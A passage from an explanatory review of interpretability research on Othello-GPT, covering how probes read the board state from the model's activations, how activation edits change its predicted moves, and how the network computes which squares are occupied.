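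Garg also gave a linear probe the network's activations in addition to the no-flip facts. Accuracy barely changed for colour, from 76.8% to 76.7%, but rose from 80.8% to 98.9% for mine and theirs. So a weighted sum of the activations can extract the effects of flips, but only relative to the player about to move. Adding a hidden layer to the probe helps greatly with colour but not with mine and theirs, as one would expect if the network had already computed the effects of flips in those terms.

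At 89.2% accuracy, Garg's nonlinear colour probe closes only 45% of the gap between the no-flip guesser's accuracy and 100%. Garg takes this as a sign that much of the probe's accuracy comes from information about who placed each disc. But Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the earlier studies, and describes the results as lower bounds. The 98.7% reported by Nanda and colleagues would close about 93% of the same gap. The original conclusion that the activations reflect flips therefore stands, and the mine/theirs labels mainly allow a simpler probe to show this with less data.

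Garg notes that a guesser that approximated flips with rules of thumb, without simulating them, would score higher than the no-flip board. It could score well above 81%, but to match the linear probes it would have to get nearly every flip right, and it would then be computing the board by another method.

### When a player has to pass

Everything so far has assumed that the turn alternates. It does not when a player has to pass, and the move list leaves passes unmarked. If there have been *n* moves and *k* passes, the player to move is

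$$p = (-1)^{n+k}$$

with +1 for Black as before. The length of the list gives *n* but not *k*. After one pass, anyone who goes by odd and even moves will have the turn wrong, and with it the label of every disc on the board, until another pass puts things right.

Nanda and colleagues describe their labels this way, with black as mine on odd steps and white as mine on even steps. Nanda's first exploration left out games with passes. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) avoid the problem by replaying each game under the rules to find out whose turn it is. Their linear probes for mine and theirs reach 99.4% to 99.5% after blocks 5 to 7, so the earlier result does not depend on the shortcut. These figures are averages over all positions, so they could be this high even if the probes failed on the few positions that follow a pass.

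Garg found that the network's top prediction was an illegal move in 1.33% of positions after a pass, compared with 0.06% of all positions. A natural explanation is that the network misidentifies whose turn it is after a pass, since that error would swap mine and theirs over the whole board.

Even so, 98.67% is a very good score for a network with no record of the pass. A network that relied on move parity alone would try to predict moves for the player who has just passed, who has no legal moves, so Othello-GPT must usually use other information. It might detect from the position that one side cannot move and reverse the labels accordingly. It might also rely on cruder cues, such as which squares are still empty, if most passes come late in the game when few squares remain. These figures measure predicted moves, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could do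 so by scoring probes only on positions after a pass, once with labels from the rules and once with labels from the move count.

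## Editing the board inside the model

A probe can read the board accurately from Othello-GPT's activations even if the model doesn't use it. The random network's activations, for example, roughly preserved which squares were occupied, but most of the moves it predicted were illegal. Editing the encoded board partway through a run tests more directly whether the model uses it.

### What an edit should change

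Take the position after Black's opening move C5. White is about to move, has a single disc on E4, and can play C4, C6 or E6. Now change D5 from black to white and leave the rest of the board alone:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | empty | empty | newly legal | empty |
| **C** | empty | still legal | Black | no longer legal |
| **D** | newly legal | Black | White (edited) | empty |
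| **E** | empty | White | Black | still legal |
| **F** | empty | empty | newly legal | empty |

C6 becomes illegal because the only disc it could trap was the one on D5, which is now white. That disc can now serve as the far end of a bracket, so B5 traps C5, D3 traps D4, and F5 traps E5. C4 and E6 stay legal because they rely on the disc on E4. The legal set changes from {C4, C6, E6} to {B5, C4, D3, E6, F5}. This change was calculated from the rules, not observed in a model run.

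No game can reach the edited board, because the first move always leaves four black discs and one white one, and the edited board has three black and two white. Memorizing which moves tend to follow which sequences would give a network no basis for predicting these five squares. If Othello-GPT predicts them after an edit to D5 alone, it is probably applying something like the rules to the board in its activations.

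### Gradient descent on the activations

Li and colleagues edited the board with the same nonlinear probes they had used to read it. To make an edit, they kept a probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activation *x* until the probe reported the board they wanted, *B*′. Each step of this gradient descent is

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where α is the step size and the loss 𝓛 is the cross-entropy between the probe's output and *B*′. Neither this loss nor the probe's training data contains the list of legal moves, so the procedure does not push the network directly towards the right predictions.

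Li and colleagues edited the residual stream only at the latest move, and a single edit did not last. In one example, they flipped the disc on C4 after block 4, but after block 5 the probe decoded the original colour again. They explain that later blocks draw on earlier information that the edit has not changed. The heads in block 5 still read from the earlier moves, so the block can recompute the square and restore the original disc. They therefore repeated the edit after every later block, and after some repetitions the model no longer reversed it.

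Starting the edits after block 3 worked best, which meant making five edits. In the first few blocks, the model has not yet formed a reliable board representation. If the edits start in the last blocks, the probe decodes the new board, but too few blocks remain to compute the new legal moves.

One vector of 512 numbers encodes all 64 squares, so an edit to one square might disturb others. Li and colleagues tried penalizing changes to the probe's output on the other 63 squares, but found no clear benefit.

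To score an edit, the researchers counted the *N* legal moves on the edited board and took the model's *N* highest-ranked moves. The error is the number of false positives (illegal moves among these *N*) plus the number of false negatives (legal moves missing from them). In the worked position, *N* is 5. If the edit had no effect, the model's top five would be C4, C6, E6 and two squares that are illegal on the original board. Unless either of those two was legal on the edited board, the list would contain three illegal moves and miss three legal ones, for an error of 6.

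Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that produced boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. The average error was 0.12 on reachable boards, compared with 2.68 for the null intervention, which scores the original predictions against the edited board. On unreachable boards it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The list of predicted moves and the list of legal moves both have *N* entries, so each illegal move in the top *N* also leaves out a legal one and adds 2 to the error. Since the smallest nonzero error is 2, the top *N* moves were exactly right for at least 94% of the reachable boards and at least 97% of the unreachable ones.

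The unreachable boards are the stricter test because they never occur in the training games, so the model cannot have learned by example which moves follow them. It is not clear why the error was even lower on these boards.

The error depends only on the ranking of the moves, so a newly legal move counts as correct even if the model gives it much less probability than the others. Li and colleagues also measured how far the predicted probabilities were from an even split among the legal moves, and saw a similar trend.

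### Adding a direction

The mine/theirs encoding makes editing much simpler. Instead of running gradient descent through a nonlinear probe, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one of the linear probe's directions to the residual stream at each block:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,p_d$$

Here *p_d* is the direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on the chosen square, and α sets the strength of the edit. In the worked position, White is about to move, so D5 changes from "theirs" to "mine" and the edit would add the "mine" direction for D5. The researchers also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction. The table shows the average errors on 1,000 test cases.

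| Edit | Null intervention | Gradient descent | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two methods flip discs about equally well, but vector addition is better at erasing them. Its ability to erase discs at all is striking, because an occupied square never becomes empty again in a real game.

Vector addition is also more convincing evidence than gradient descent, because the experimenter chooses only how strongly to add a fixed direction. Gradient descent can produce the desired probe output in many ways, some of which may involve activations that the network would never produce itself.

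The strength of the edit does need tuning, however, and a strong enough edit in any direction might change the predictions. A chess experiment provides a control for this. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on chess games and used linear probes to remove from its internal board state the piece it was about to move. They measured how much of the model's probability fell on moves that were legal without that piece. This share rose from 41.0% before the edit to 88.8% after it. The initial share was low because the model puts about 60% of its probability on its top move, which is impossible without the piece.

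Davis and colleagues then added random vectors of the same length. The model's top prediction stayed the same in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe edits. So the effect depends on the vector's direction, since length alone changes very little. They also added the model's own activations from six tokens later in the game, at the same strength. Only 62.0% of the probability then fell on moves that were legal in the later position, so even a real activation was a poor substitute for the probe's direction.

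An edit in the right direction also needs the right strength. Davis and colleagues scaled their vectors to half the length of the normalized activation. Much smaller vectors had little or no effect, and vectors ten times as long produced nonsense. The best strength may also depend on the length of the game. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, recommend reducing it exponentially as the input gets longer. For Othello, *MetaOthello* (2026) repeats the edit at every layer with a fixed factor of 5, but warns that this may be too strong and that the factor is not fully optimized.

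### Latent saliency maps

Editing can also help explain a single prediction. Li and colleagues introduced the latent saliency map, which shows how much a predicted move depends on each square of the encoded board. To make one, they choose a legal move and record its probability, *p*₀. For each square *s*, they start again from the original activations, edit that square alone, and record the move's new probability, *p_s*. The square's score is

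$$S_s = p_0 - p_s$$

A square scores high if changing it makes the move less likely. Each square's colour on the map shows its score minus the average. In the worked position before the edit, a map for C6 should highlight D5, the disc it traps, and E4, the disc at the far end. C5 is next to C6 but should score low because it is not part of the bracket.

In the maps for the synthetic model, the squares that make the move legal score high, and in almost all cases the other squares score lower. In the championship model, the squares that matter for legality usually score high, but so do many others. Li and colleagues attribute this to expert moves depending on complex features of the whole board. This is plausible, but the edits to the championship model may also be less precise. At their best, the nonlinear probes that guide the edits mislabelled 9.4% of squares for the championship model and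 1.7% for the synthetic model.

The method also misses some squares that matter. Suppose a move traps two discs in one line. If the nearer disc changes colour, the move becomes illegal, but if the farther one does, the move stays legal and traps only one disc. Li and colleagues found that only the nearer disc stands out on the map.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem with moves that trap discs in several directions. After C5 and C4, for example, E3 stays legal as long as one of its two brackets remains, so neither E4 nor D4 should score high. Editing one square at a time can show that a line needs all of its squares, but not that any one of several lines is enough to make the move legal. They leave this for future work. Editing squares in pairs would be one approach, since changing E4 and D4 together makes E3 illegal.

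Hazineh and colleagues made a version that also works for illegal moves. They flipped each disc in turn after block 5 and recorded how each flip changed a move's score before the softmax. The score rose when the edit should have made an illegal move legal and fell when it should have made a legal move illegal.

### Where an edit takes hold

Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough blocks. They suggest that information from earlier blocks may remain in the residual stream alongside the edit, or that the network may repair itself, as language models sometimes do after an intervention.

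Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT with dropout, which may encourage such repair. Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero during training, so a network does better if it keeps more than one copy of important information. Nanda saw a hint of this redundancy in his first experiments. The last MLP layer lowered the score of one move, but lowered it less after he altered another part of the model.

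A single edit can be enough to change which moves the model predicts, if it is made at the right depth and strength. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a model of the same design on 5 million random games and flipped two discs with one round of vector addition after block 3. The model stopped predicting the moves that had become illegal and gave the newly legal ones about as much probability as the other legal moves. Baldwin also got nearly ideal results when placing a disc on an empty square. These results matter because edits that only worked when repeated might be overpowering the model instead of changing something it uses. Edits after the last block are especially suspect because they act directly on the move scores.

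These results need not conflict with the repair that Li and colleagues saw. Gradient descent moves the activation only until the probe's output matches the new board, and later blocks may easily reverse such a small change. A tuned vector can move the activation further, so the new disc remains even if later blocks partly reverse the edit.

Hazineh and colleagues tested single edits at every depth. For a position with two possible next moves, they ran the model on the game with the second move and edited one block's output to encode the board after the first. If the model uses the board at that depth, its move scores should resemble those it gives after the first move. The edits worked best in the middle blocks and early in the game, although the repeated edits of Nanda and colleagues also worked in the second half of games. Single edits after blocks 6 and 7 had no effect, even though probes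 classified 99.5% of squares correctly there.

Editing failed in a similar way in a model with only one block. A linear probe could read most of the model's board, but editing that board did not change the predictions as expected. A simple explanation is that the board is complete only after the block, when only the unembedding remains. The unembedding takes weighted sums, so it cannot compute whether several squares together form a bracket.

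Baldwin replaced the whole board at once, using the pseudoinverse of a linear probe's matrix. The pseudoinverse is the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that is not square, and it turns scores for the whole board back into an activation. Baldwin built an activation this way from a position in one game and replaced the residual stream with it while the model was processing another game.

This replacement destroys everything in the stream that the probes do not capture, and the heads in later blocks still attend to the moves of the original game. Even so, the model could produce predictions that closely matched the new board. In about 28,000 tests, the replacement worked best after blocks 3 and 4. If it was made earlier, the remaining blocks mostly restored the original board, and if it was made later, the new vector lacked information that the model had already computed about legal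 moves.

### Measuring editability

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained their own copy of the model and compared three ways of editing it on the same 1,000 cases. In each case they flipped one disc after 20 moves. The first method makes a single vector edit along the linear probe's directions. The second uses gradient descent through a nonlinear probe and repeats the edit at later blocks. The third, the inverse map, uses a small network trained to turn a board into a matching activation, which then replaces the residual stream at the latest move.

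They scored each edit in two ways. The Edit Index covers only the squares whose legality should change. If *d*_old is the distance between the model's predictions and the ideal ones for the original board, and *d*_new is the distance to the ideal ones for the edited board, then

$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}}$$

The first score runs from −1, when the predictions match the original board, to +1, when they match the edited one. The second score, Edit Fidelity, covers all the moves. It gives the share of the unedited model's error that the edit removes, so 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than not editing the model, and a negative value is worse.

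All three methods worked. They raised the index from −0.93 without an edit to between +0.81 and +0.83, with fidelities of 0.62 to 0.72, and worked about equally well on reachable and unreachable boards. The fidelities show that the edits still left roughly 30% to 40% of the error in the predicted probabilities, which the ranking-based error may not reflect.

The next table shows how well the inverse map performed at each depth. The second column gives the share of errors a nonlinear probe avoids when reading the board, compared with always guessing each square's most common state.

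| After block | Probe skill | Edit Index | Edit Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | −0.20 | −0.99 |
| 1 | 0.88 | −0.03 | −0.64 |
| 2 | 0.93 | +0.26 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 0.95 | +0.57 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.97 | +0.81 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.97 | +0.39 | −0.21 |
| 6 | 0.98 | +0.22 | −1.03 |
| 7 | 0.98 | +0.16 | −2.08 |

The inverse map succeeds only after blocks 3 and 4, where Baldwin's replacements also worked best. Li and colleagues got their best results when they began their repeated edits at block 3. The probes, however, are most accurate after block 7, where replacing the board does the most damage.

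Late replacements with the inverse map fail at least partly because they delete other information from the residual stream. When Brodjian and colleagues replaced the stream with the inverse map of the unedited board, which should change nothing, it spoiled the predictions everywhere except after blocks 3 and 4. The late failures alone therefore do not show that the model has stopped using the board. But the vector edits and gradient descent also fail if they start after block 5 or later, although they leave most of the stream in place. Together, these results suggest that by then the model has already extracted the board information it uses.

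In another test that supports this, Brodjian and colleagues blocked each position's access to earlier moves from a certain block onwards. Blocking access from block 6 raised the model's cross-entropy loss by only 0.013 nats. Blocking it from block 5 raised the loss by 0.076 nats, and from block 4 or earlier by more than 0.258. The model therefore gathers most of the information it uses from earlier moves by the end of block 4. If the board is edited before this point, later blocks are still computing it from the moves and can counteract the edit.

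### Side effects

Even a well-placed edit can change more than the researcher intended. In one of Baldwin's examples, flipping A1 from white to black should not have affected the legal moves, but the model gave B4 a low probability, which was wrong for the intended board. The probe directions for A1 and B2 overlap, so the edit also flipped B2. The model's prediction was correct for the board decoded from the edited activations using the probes.

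Baldwin could not tell whether the model mixes the two squares or the probe had learned that one square's colour helps predict the other's. Either way, small errors like this would add up when flipping ten or more discs one by one, so Baldwin replaced the whole board at once.

Baldwin also edited the model's representation of whose turn it is. Linear probes for this were over 99% accurate, and their directions for "Black to play" and "White to play" were almost exact opposites. In one example where White was to move, Baldwin added the "Black to play" direction after block 0. The model then predicted nearly the right moves for Black, along with two illegal ones.

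The encoded board changed over the next few blocks, not immediately, as the model recomputed it for the new player, and the result contained some mistakes. This suggests that the model uses the turn to work out which discs belong to the current player and which to the opponent. These edits still had a reasonable effect after block 2, but they worked poorly in the first several moves of a game.

Another experiment shows that a feature can be easy to read but hard to edit. Baldwin trained a model on games in which the players favoured one corner of the board, choosing the legal move closest to it 80% of the time. Probes identified the favoured corner with up to 99% accuracy. But probes on the original model, which had never been trained on such games, reached 93%, so most of this accuracy could come from the position of the discs.

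Editing the preference only partly worked. With repeated edits, Baldwin could sometimes change the model's most probable move, but the original move kept a high probability. Stronger edits made the model give all moves similar probabilities, legal or illegal. The probes showed that the edit immediately disrupted the encoded board, but later blocks restored it.

### Boards that probes can read but not edit

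Brodjian and colleagues also trained models on three simpler versions of Othello. In two of them, a player may place a disc next to any of their own discs, but only one of the two versions flips the discs this traps. The third keeps the usual rule for placing discs but never flips any. The table gives the skill of the linear probe and the best Edit Index of each method.

| Rules | Probe skill | Vector edit | Gradient descent | Inverse map |
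|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Probes decode the board accurately in all four models, and most accurately in the one where every edit fails completely. The edits fail because that model was trained on games with standard placement and no flips. Every such game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so a square's position determines the colour of its disc. The model therefore doesn't need to represent colour separately, and its training games contain no examples of a square holding a disc of the other colour.

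The model with adjacent placement and no flips must use disc ownership in some form, because its legal moves depend on who owns which disc and its loss of 2.435 nats is almost as low as the best possible 2.433. Yet at first no method could edit it reliably. Brodjian and colleagues then fitted an inverse map only to positions after 20 moves, and the model's Edit Index rose to +0.86. The same map worked at nearby even-numbered moves but failed at odd-numbered ones, when the other player is to move. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a feature, because the researcher may have the wrong map between the feature and the activations.

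A successful edit can also be misleading if it relies on an inverse map. Brodjian and colleagues also trained a model on Rayworld, a simulated plane with two moving discs, given to the model only as a one-dimensional image. Probes could decode the discs' coordinates, but editing along the probe directions did not move a disc in the model's predictions. Editing with the inverse map did, apparently by writing a partly finished image of the next frame into the activations, so the model may never have used coordinates. In standard Othello, edits along the probe directions work as well as edits with the inverse map, which is much better evidence that the model uses the board state that the probes decode.

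## What squares, model sizes and rule variants share

The linear probes of Nanda and colleagues use 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. The probes treat these directions as unrelated, even when they share a square ("D5 mine" and "D5 theirs") or a label ("D5 mine" and "E3 mine"). In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Andrew Lee, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg looked for common parts from which all the directions could be built.

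### Binding squares to labels

They used the tensor product representation, a scheme that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing structured information in neural networks. Each square *s* has a vector **r**_s and each label *c* has a vector **f**_c. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other binds the label to the square and gives a matrix, **r**_s **f**_c^⊤. The sum of 64 such matrices represents the whole board:

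$$\mathbf{B} = \sum_{s} \mathbf{r}_s\, \mathbf{f}_{y(s)}^{\top}$$

where *y*(*s*) is the label on square *s*. To read a square, one multiplies **B** by the square's vector on one side and by a label's vector on the other. If the square vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles, the other 63 squares drop out:

$$\mathbf{r}_s^{\top}\, \mathbf{B}\, \mathbf{f}_c = \mathbf{f}_{y(s)} \cdot \mathbf{f}_c$$

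This score is highest for the correct label, provided the label vectors have equal length. When there are fewer dimensions than squares, the square vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other, so the squares interfere slightly with one another.

The probe learns both sets of vectors and a linear map from the 512 numbers in the residual stream to **B**. The score for a given square and label is still a weighted sum of those 512 numbers, so the tensor product probe is a linear probe whose directions must be built from shared parts.

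With 52 numbers per square vector and two per label vector, it reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. But three labels need only two directions per square, so separate probes could use just 65,536 weights. Sharing parts between squares therefore accounts for only about 9,000 of the weights saved.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg also tested whether a generic compression would work as well as the tensor product probe. They used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix approximation, to reduce a trained linear probe to fewer independent directions. With as many weights as the tensor product probe, the reduced probe had 80 directions and was 85% accurate. It needed 120 directions, and 50% more weights, to reach 99%. This suggests that the directions have more structure than a generic compression captures, but the comparison favours the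 tensor product probe, which they trained for accuracy in its compressed form. That probe also reads 104 numbers from the stream (52 times 2), not far below 120.

### A map of the board

As expected, one axis of the label vectors separates empty from occupied and the other separates mine from theirs. For each square, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg found the squares with the most similar vectors. About 60% of these were that square's neighbours on the board, and most of the others were in the same row, column or diagonal.

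Li and colleagues had seen a similar grid in their probes, but a jumbled version also appeared in probes of a random network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the analysis with the mine/theirs probes and found a clearer grid, but did not determine how much of the grid came from the probing method.

To test this, the tensor product study kept the same boards but replaced Othello-GPT's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each square and its label. Any grid that remained had to come from the boards or the probe. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were for Othello-GPT, and 24% for the random codes. In a second control, with random square contents, they explained 3%. So regularities in Othello positions account for part of the map, but Othello-GPT's activations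 add to it.

Which squares look similar also depends on how the probe is built. Stretching the square vectors and adjusting the linear map to compensate leaves every score unchanged but changes which squares look similar. In a version with separate vectors for rows and columns, and enough dimensions for all of them, the eight row vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, so row A was no more similar to row B than to row H. The similarity between neighbours appears when the probe has too few dimensions and the vectors have to share them.

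The researchers also used the probe to edit the model's board representation. To change a square, they swapped its old label vector for a new one in **B**, converted the difference into a residual-stream vector, and added that vector in every block. Errors on 1,000 test cases were close to zero, even when several squares were edited at once. Ordinary linear probes did about as well, which is unsurprising because their directions are nearly the same. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg do not claim that Othello-GPT itself computes tensor products or keeps squares and labels in separate parts of the stream.

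*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tested whether the residual stream holds a second copy of the board, since training with dropout can encourage redundancy. It removed a square's two probe directions from the activations and trained a new linear probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the chance level for three equally common labels. This is strong evidence against a second linear copy at the depth tested, but later blocks might still repair the board representation after an edit.

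### Smaller networks

Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with one to eight blocks and either one or eight heads per block. Even the smallest, with one block and one head, predicted a legal move about 95% of the time on 500 validation games. The other four networks they report did so 98.6% to 99.9% of the time.

Linear-probe accuracy after a given block hardly depended on how many blocks followed. After the first block, for example, it was similar in networks with one, four and eight blocks. In the eight-block network it was 90.8%, or about six wrong squares per board. Garg's baseline, which assigns each disc to the player who placed it and ignores flips, gets 81%. If the two test sets are comparable, the probe after one block makes about half as many errors as that baseline.

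Editing fails in networks with only one block, but in a network with four blocks and one head per block, it worked much as it did in the full Othello-GPT. The smaller network has four attention heads in total, compared with 64 in Othello-GPT.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports highly similar board features in seven language models trained on Othello, so the board code is not specific to this architecture either.

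### Two games in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Aviral Chawla, Galen Hall and Juniper Lovato trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on two games at once, standard Othello (which they call Classic) and a variant of it. The training data contained 20 million random move sequences from each game, with no labels showing which game a sequence came from.

| Game | Legal moves | Trapped discs |
|---|---|---|
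| Classic | Must trap a disc | All flip |
| NoMidFlip | Must trap a disc | Only the two at the ends of the trapped line flip |
| DelFlank | Next to one of the player's own discs | Leave the board |
| Iago | As in Classic | As in Classic, but with the tokens for the squares scrambled |

In NoMidFlip, a move that traps D3, D4 and D5 in one line flips only D3 and D5. Its rules differ from Classic's only when a player traps three or more discs in a line. DelFlank differs more from Classic, because it starts from a more spread-out position and an occupied square can become empty again.

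Networks trained on two games performed almost as well as those trained on one. On a scale where 1 means ideal probabilities and 0 means equal probability for every token, the two-game networks scored 0.983 to 0.996 and the one-game networks scored 0.988 to 0.997.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato then trained a separate linear probe for each game on the same mixed network and measured the cosine similarity of corresponding directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also searched for the rotation of the 512-dimensional space that best aligned the two sets of directions. A good match after rotation would mean that both games have the same arrangement of directions in different orientations.

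| Compared with Classic | Similarity | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in early and late blocks | slightly higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | over 0.90 in most blocks |
| Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random baseline | about 0.03 | about 0.68 |

The random baseline is high after rotation because a rotation in 512 dimensions has enough freedom to turn 192 vectors towards arbitrary targets. All three variants are still well above it.

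Edits also transferred between games. Classic's directions changed the predicted moves in each variant almost as accurately as the variant's own directions did. For NoMidFlip, this follows from how similar its directions are to Classic's. It is more surprising for DelFlank, where the similarity is 0.67. A Classic vector pushes the activations about two thirds as far along the DelFlank direction as DelFlank's own vector does, but the edits were strong and applied in all eight blocks, which could make up the difference. The two games' representations clearly overlap, but weaker edits in single blocks would better test whether they are interchangeable.

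### The same game in different tokens

An earlier experiment varied the tokens but kept the rules. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) trained networks on Othello games written in several artificial languages, each with its own tokens for the squares. They trained a nonlinear probe on games in one language and tested it on another. When the two languages shared no tokens, the probe got 53% of squares right, not much better than always predicting "empty". When they shared the tokens for two moves, it got 97%. With four shared tokens, it reached 97% even if one language used several tokens for a single move.

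Edits showed the same pattern. When the languages were aligned, editing with the other language's probe gave an average error of 0.20, compared with 0.19 using the language's own probe. Without alignment, the error with the other language's probe was 2.75, no better than the 2.68 of the null intervention.

Some probes read the other language's board almost perfectly but with black and white reversed, and Hua and colleagues counted these as aligned. The mine/theirs encoding may explain this, because a colour probe that gets the turn wrong in the other language would get every disc's colour wrong.

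When Hua and colleagues trained a network further on one language, its predictions in the other improved only if both languages used a common set of output tokens. Without that common set, its predictions did not improve, even when the languages shared eight tokens and the network represented the board in the same way for both.

The Iago experiment suggests another way to interpret the 53%. Chawla, Hall and Lovato found a single rotation that translates between Classic and Iago directions at nearly every depth, even though the two sets of directions are almost perpendicular and a probe for one should be nearly useless for the other. They ran the network on Classic games and rotated the residual stream after one block. The remaining blocks then predicted the correct Iago tokens almost perfectly. This worked poorly only after the last block, because no blocks remained to process the rotated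 activations.

Hua and colleagues tested probes without rotating them, so they would have missed a match that appears only after rotation. Their unaligned languages may have encoded the same kind of board in different directions. But a rotation could equally align two separate copies of the game, each with its own neurons. The Iago result shows that the two codes have the same structure, but not that the network computes them with the same parts.

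### Where the games separate

If NoMidFlip and Classic share most of their board code, the network needs some way to handle move lists that are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The ideal prediction for such a list *m* is a weighted mixture:

$$P(x \mid m) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid m)\, \frac{\mathbb{1}[x \text{ is legal in } g]}{N_g}$$

Here *P*(*g* | *m*) is the probability that the list comes from game *g*, and *N_g* is the number of legal moves in that game. If both games are equally likely and Classic has ten legal moves, a move legal only in Classic should get probability 1/20.

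Up to block 3, linear probes for the probability of each game did no better than a baseline that used only the list of moves. From block 4 on, they were about 90% accurate. The board directions also diverged with depth, mostly for squares where the two games often disagree. By block 7, how often the games disagreed on a square explained 95% of the variation in how far its directions differed.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato traced the split to a few components. The MLP in block 3 writes a signal for squares where the two boards differ and almost nothing for the others. One attention head in block 4 passes this information on, and the MLP in that block processes it further.

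They then steered these components on ambiguous move lists and measured the probability the network gave to moves that are legal in only one of the games. Classic-only moves received 48% of this probability before steering, 68% after steering towards Classic, and 1% after steering towards NoMidFlip. Steering through the next most influential head in block 4 had no effect. It is not clear why the network was so much easier to steer towards NoMidFlip. Disabling the components lowered the total probability of legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, because most predictions do not depend on telling the games apart.

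With DelFlank, the network settles on one game much earlier. Random DelFlank games rarely remain legal in Classic for long. Out of 20 million, about 19,500 should still be ambiguous (legal in both games) at move 5, and about 19 at move 10. The network therefore gains almost nothing from maintaining both boards on long ambiguous lists. On such lists, the DelFlank probe after block 4 was only about 67% accurate, compared with 99% for the Classic probe.

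Steering partly restored the DelFlank board, but only in early blocks. Adding a vector for DelFlank after block 1 raised the later probe's accuracy to 77% and shifted the predictions towards DelFlank's legal moves, while adding one after block 4 had almost no effect on the predictions. The exact blocks may differ in another network, since Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained each model only once and on equal shares of two games.

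## From the move list to the board

Probes and edits locate a representation of the board in Othello-GPT's residual stream, but they don't explain how the model computes it from a list of square names. For each square, the model has to compute whether it holds a disc, who owned that disc before the latest move, and whether the latest move flipped it. Researchers have a nearly complete account of how the model identifies occupied squares, a rough account of how it carries ownership from one move to the next, and only fragments of an account of how it computes flips.

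### Which squares are occupied

Apart from the four central squares, which always hold discs, a square is occupied exactly when its token appears in the list. Attention heads can collect this information in a single step. Nanda and colleagues describe the heads in block 0 as broadcasting each move to later positions. When head *h* attends to a move *m*, it adds a multiple of the following vector to the stream:

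$$\text{played}_h(m) = W_O^h\, W_V^h\, \text{Emb}(m)$$

Here Emb(*m*) is the learned vector for the move, *W_V* produces the head's value vector, and *W_O* converts the result back to 512 numbers. Nanda and colleagues calculated these vectors from the weights alone and compared them with the linear probe's "empty" direction for the same square. The average cosine similarity over the 60 playable squares was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. So when a head reads the token A4, it writes something close to "A4 is not empty".

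Probe accuracy rises at the same point. Before block 0, when the residual stream contains only the latest move and its position in the move sequence, a probe classified squares as empty or occupied with 76.8% accuracy. After block 0's attention heads, but before its MLP, accuracy rose to 98.9%.

To find out which heads were responsible, Nanda and colleagues took 4,569 partial games that included A4 and replaced that move with another that kept the game legal. They measured how much this changed each head's output along the "empty" direction for A4. The heads responsible depended on who had played A4, because some heads responded only to one player's moves and some only to the other's.

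*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) links to two research notes that trace the circuits in more detail. One of them, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, describes the attention patterns of five of the eight heads in block 0. Head 0.2 means head 2 in block 0.

| Head | Moves it attends to | Who made them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | mainly one before the latest | player about to move |
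| 0.0, 0.7 | one, three, five and so on before the latest | player about to move |
| 0.3 | mainly two before the latest | opponent |
| 0.6 | two, four, six and so on before the latest | opponent |

The note follows the signal through heads 0.2 and 0.3 step by step. In one game, a player takes B3, and at the next move head 0.2 copies this fact forward and pushes the stream away from "B3 is empty". The roles of heads 0.0, 0.6 and 0.7 in recording older moves are a conjecture based on their attention patterns.

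The latest move's vector is already in the stream at the current position, so the model doesn't need to copy it there. Most of the processing of this move happens in the block 0 MLP, which seems to have one detector neuron for each of the 60 playable squares. Each neuron fires only when its square is the latest move. L0N1442 is the detector for B3, and L0N1198 is the detector for B5. Almost all of L0N1442's input comes from the move's own vector, and very little comes from attention.

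It is unclear why the network has these detectors, because the move's vector could point away from "empty" without them. The note suggests that the network has spare capacity and stores the information twice. The detectors may also be useful to later neurons, and at least one neuron in block 1 reads from them.

### Why heads follow one player

Finding the empty squares gives heads no reason to distinguish between the players, since a square is occupied whoever played there. Ownership does. Let *m_t* be a disc's label after move *t*, with +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". If nobody flips the disc during the next *k* moves and nobody passes, the label changes sign each time the turn passes, so

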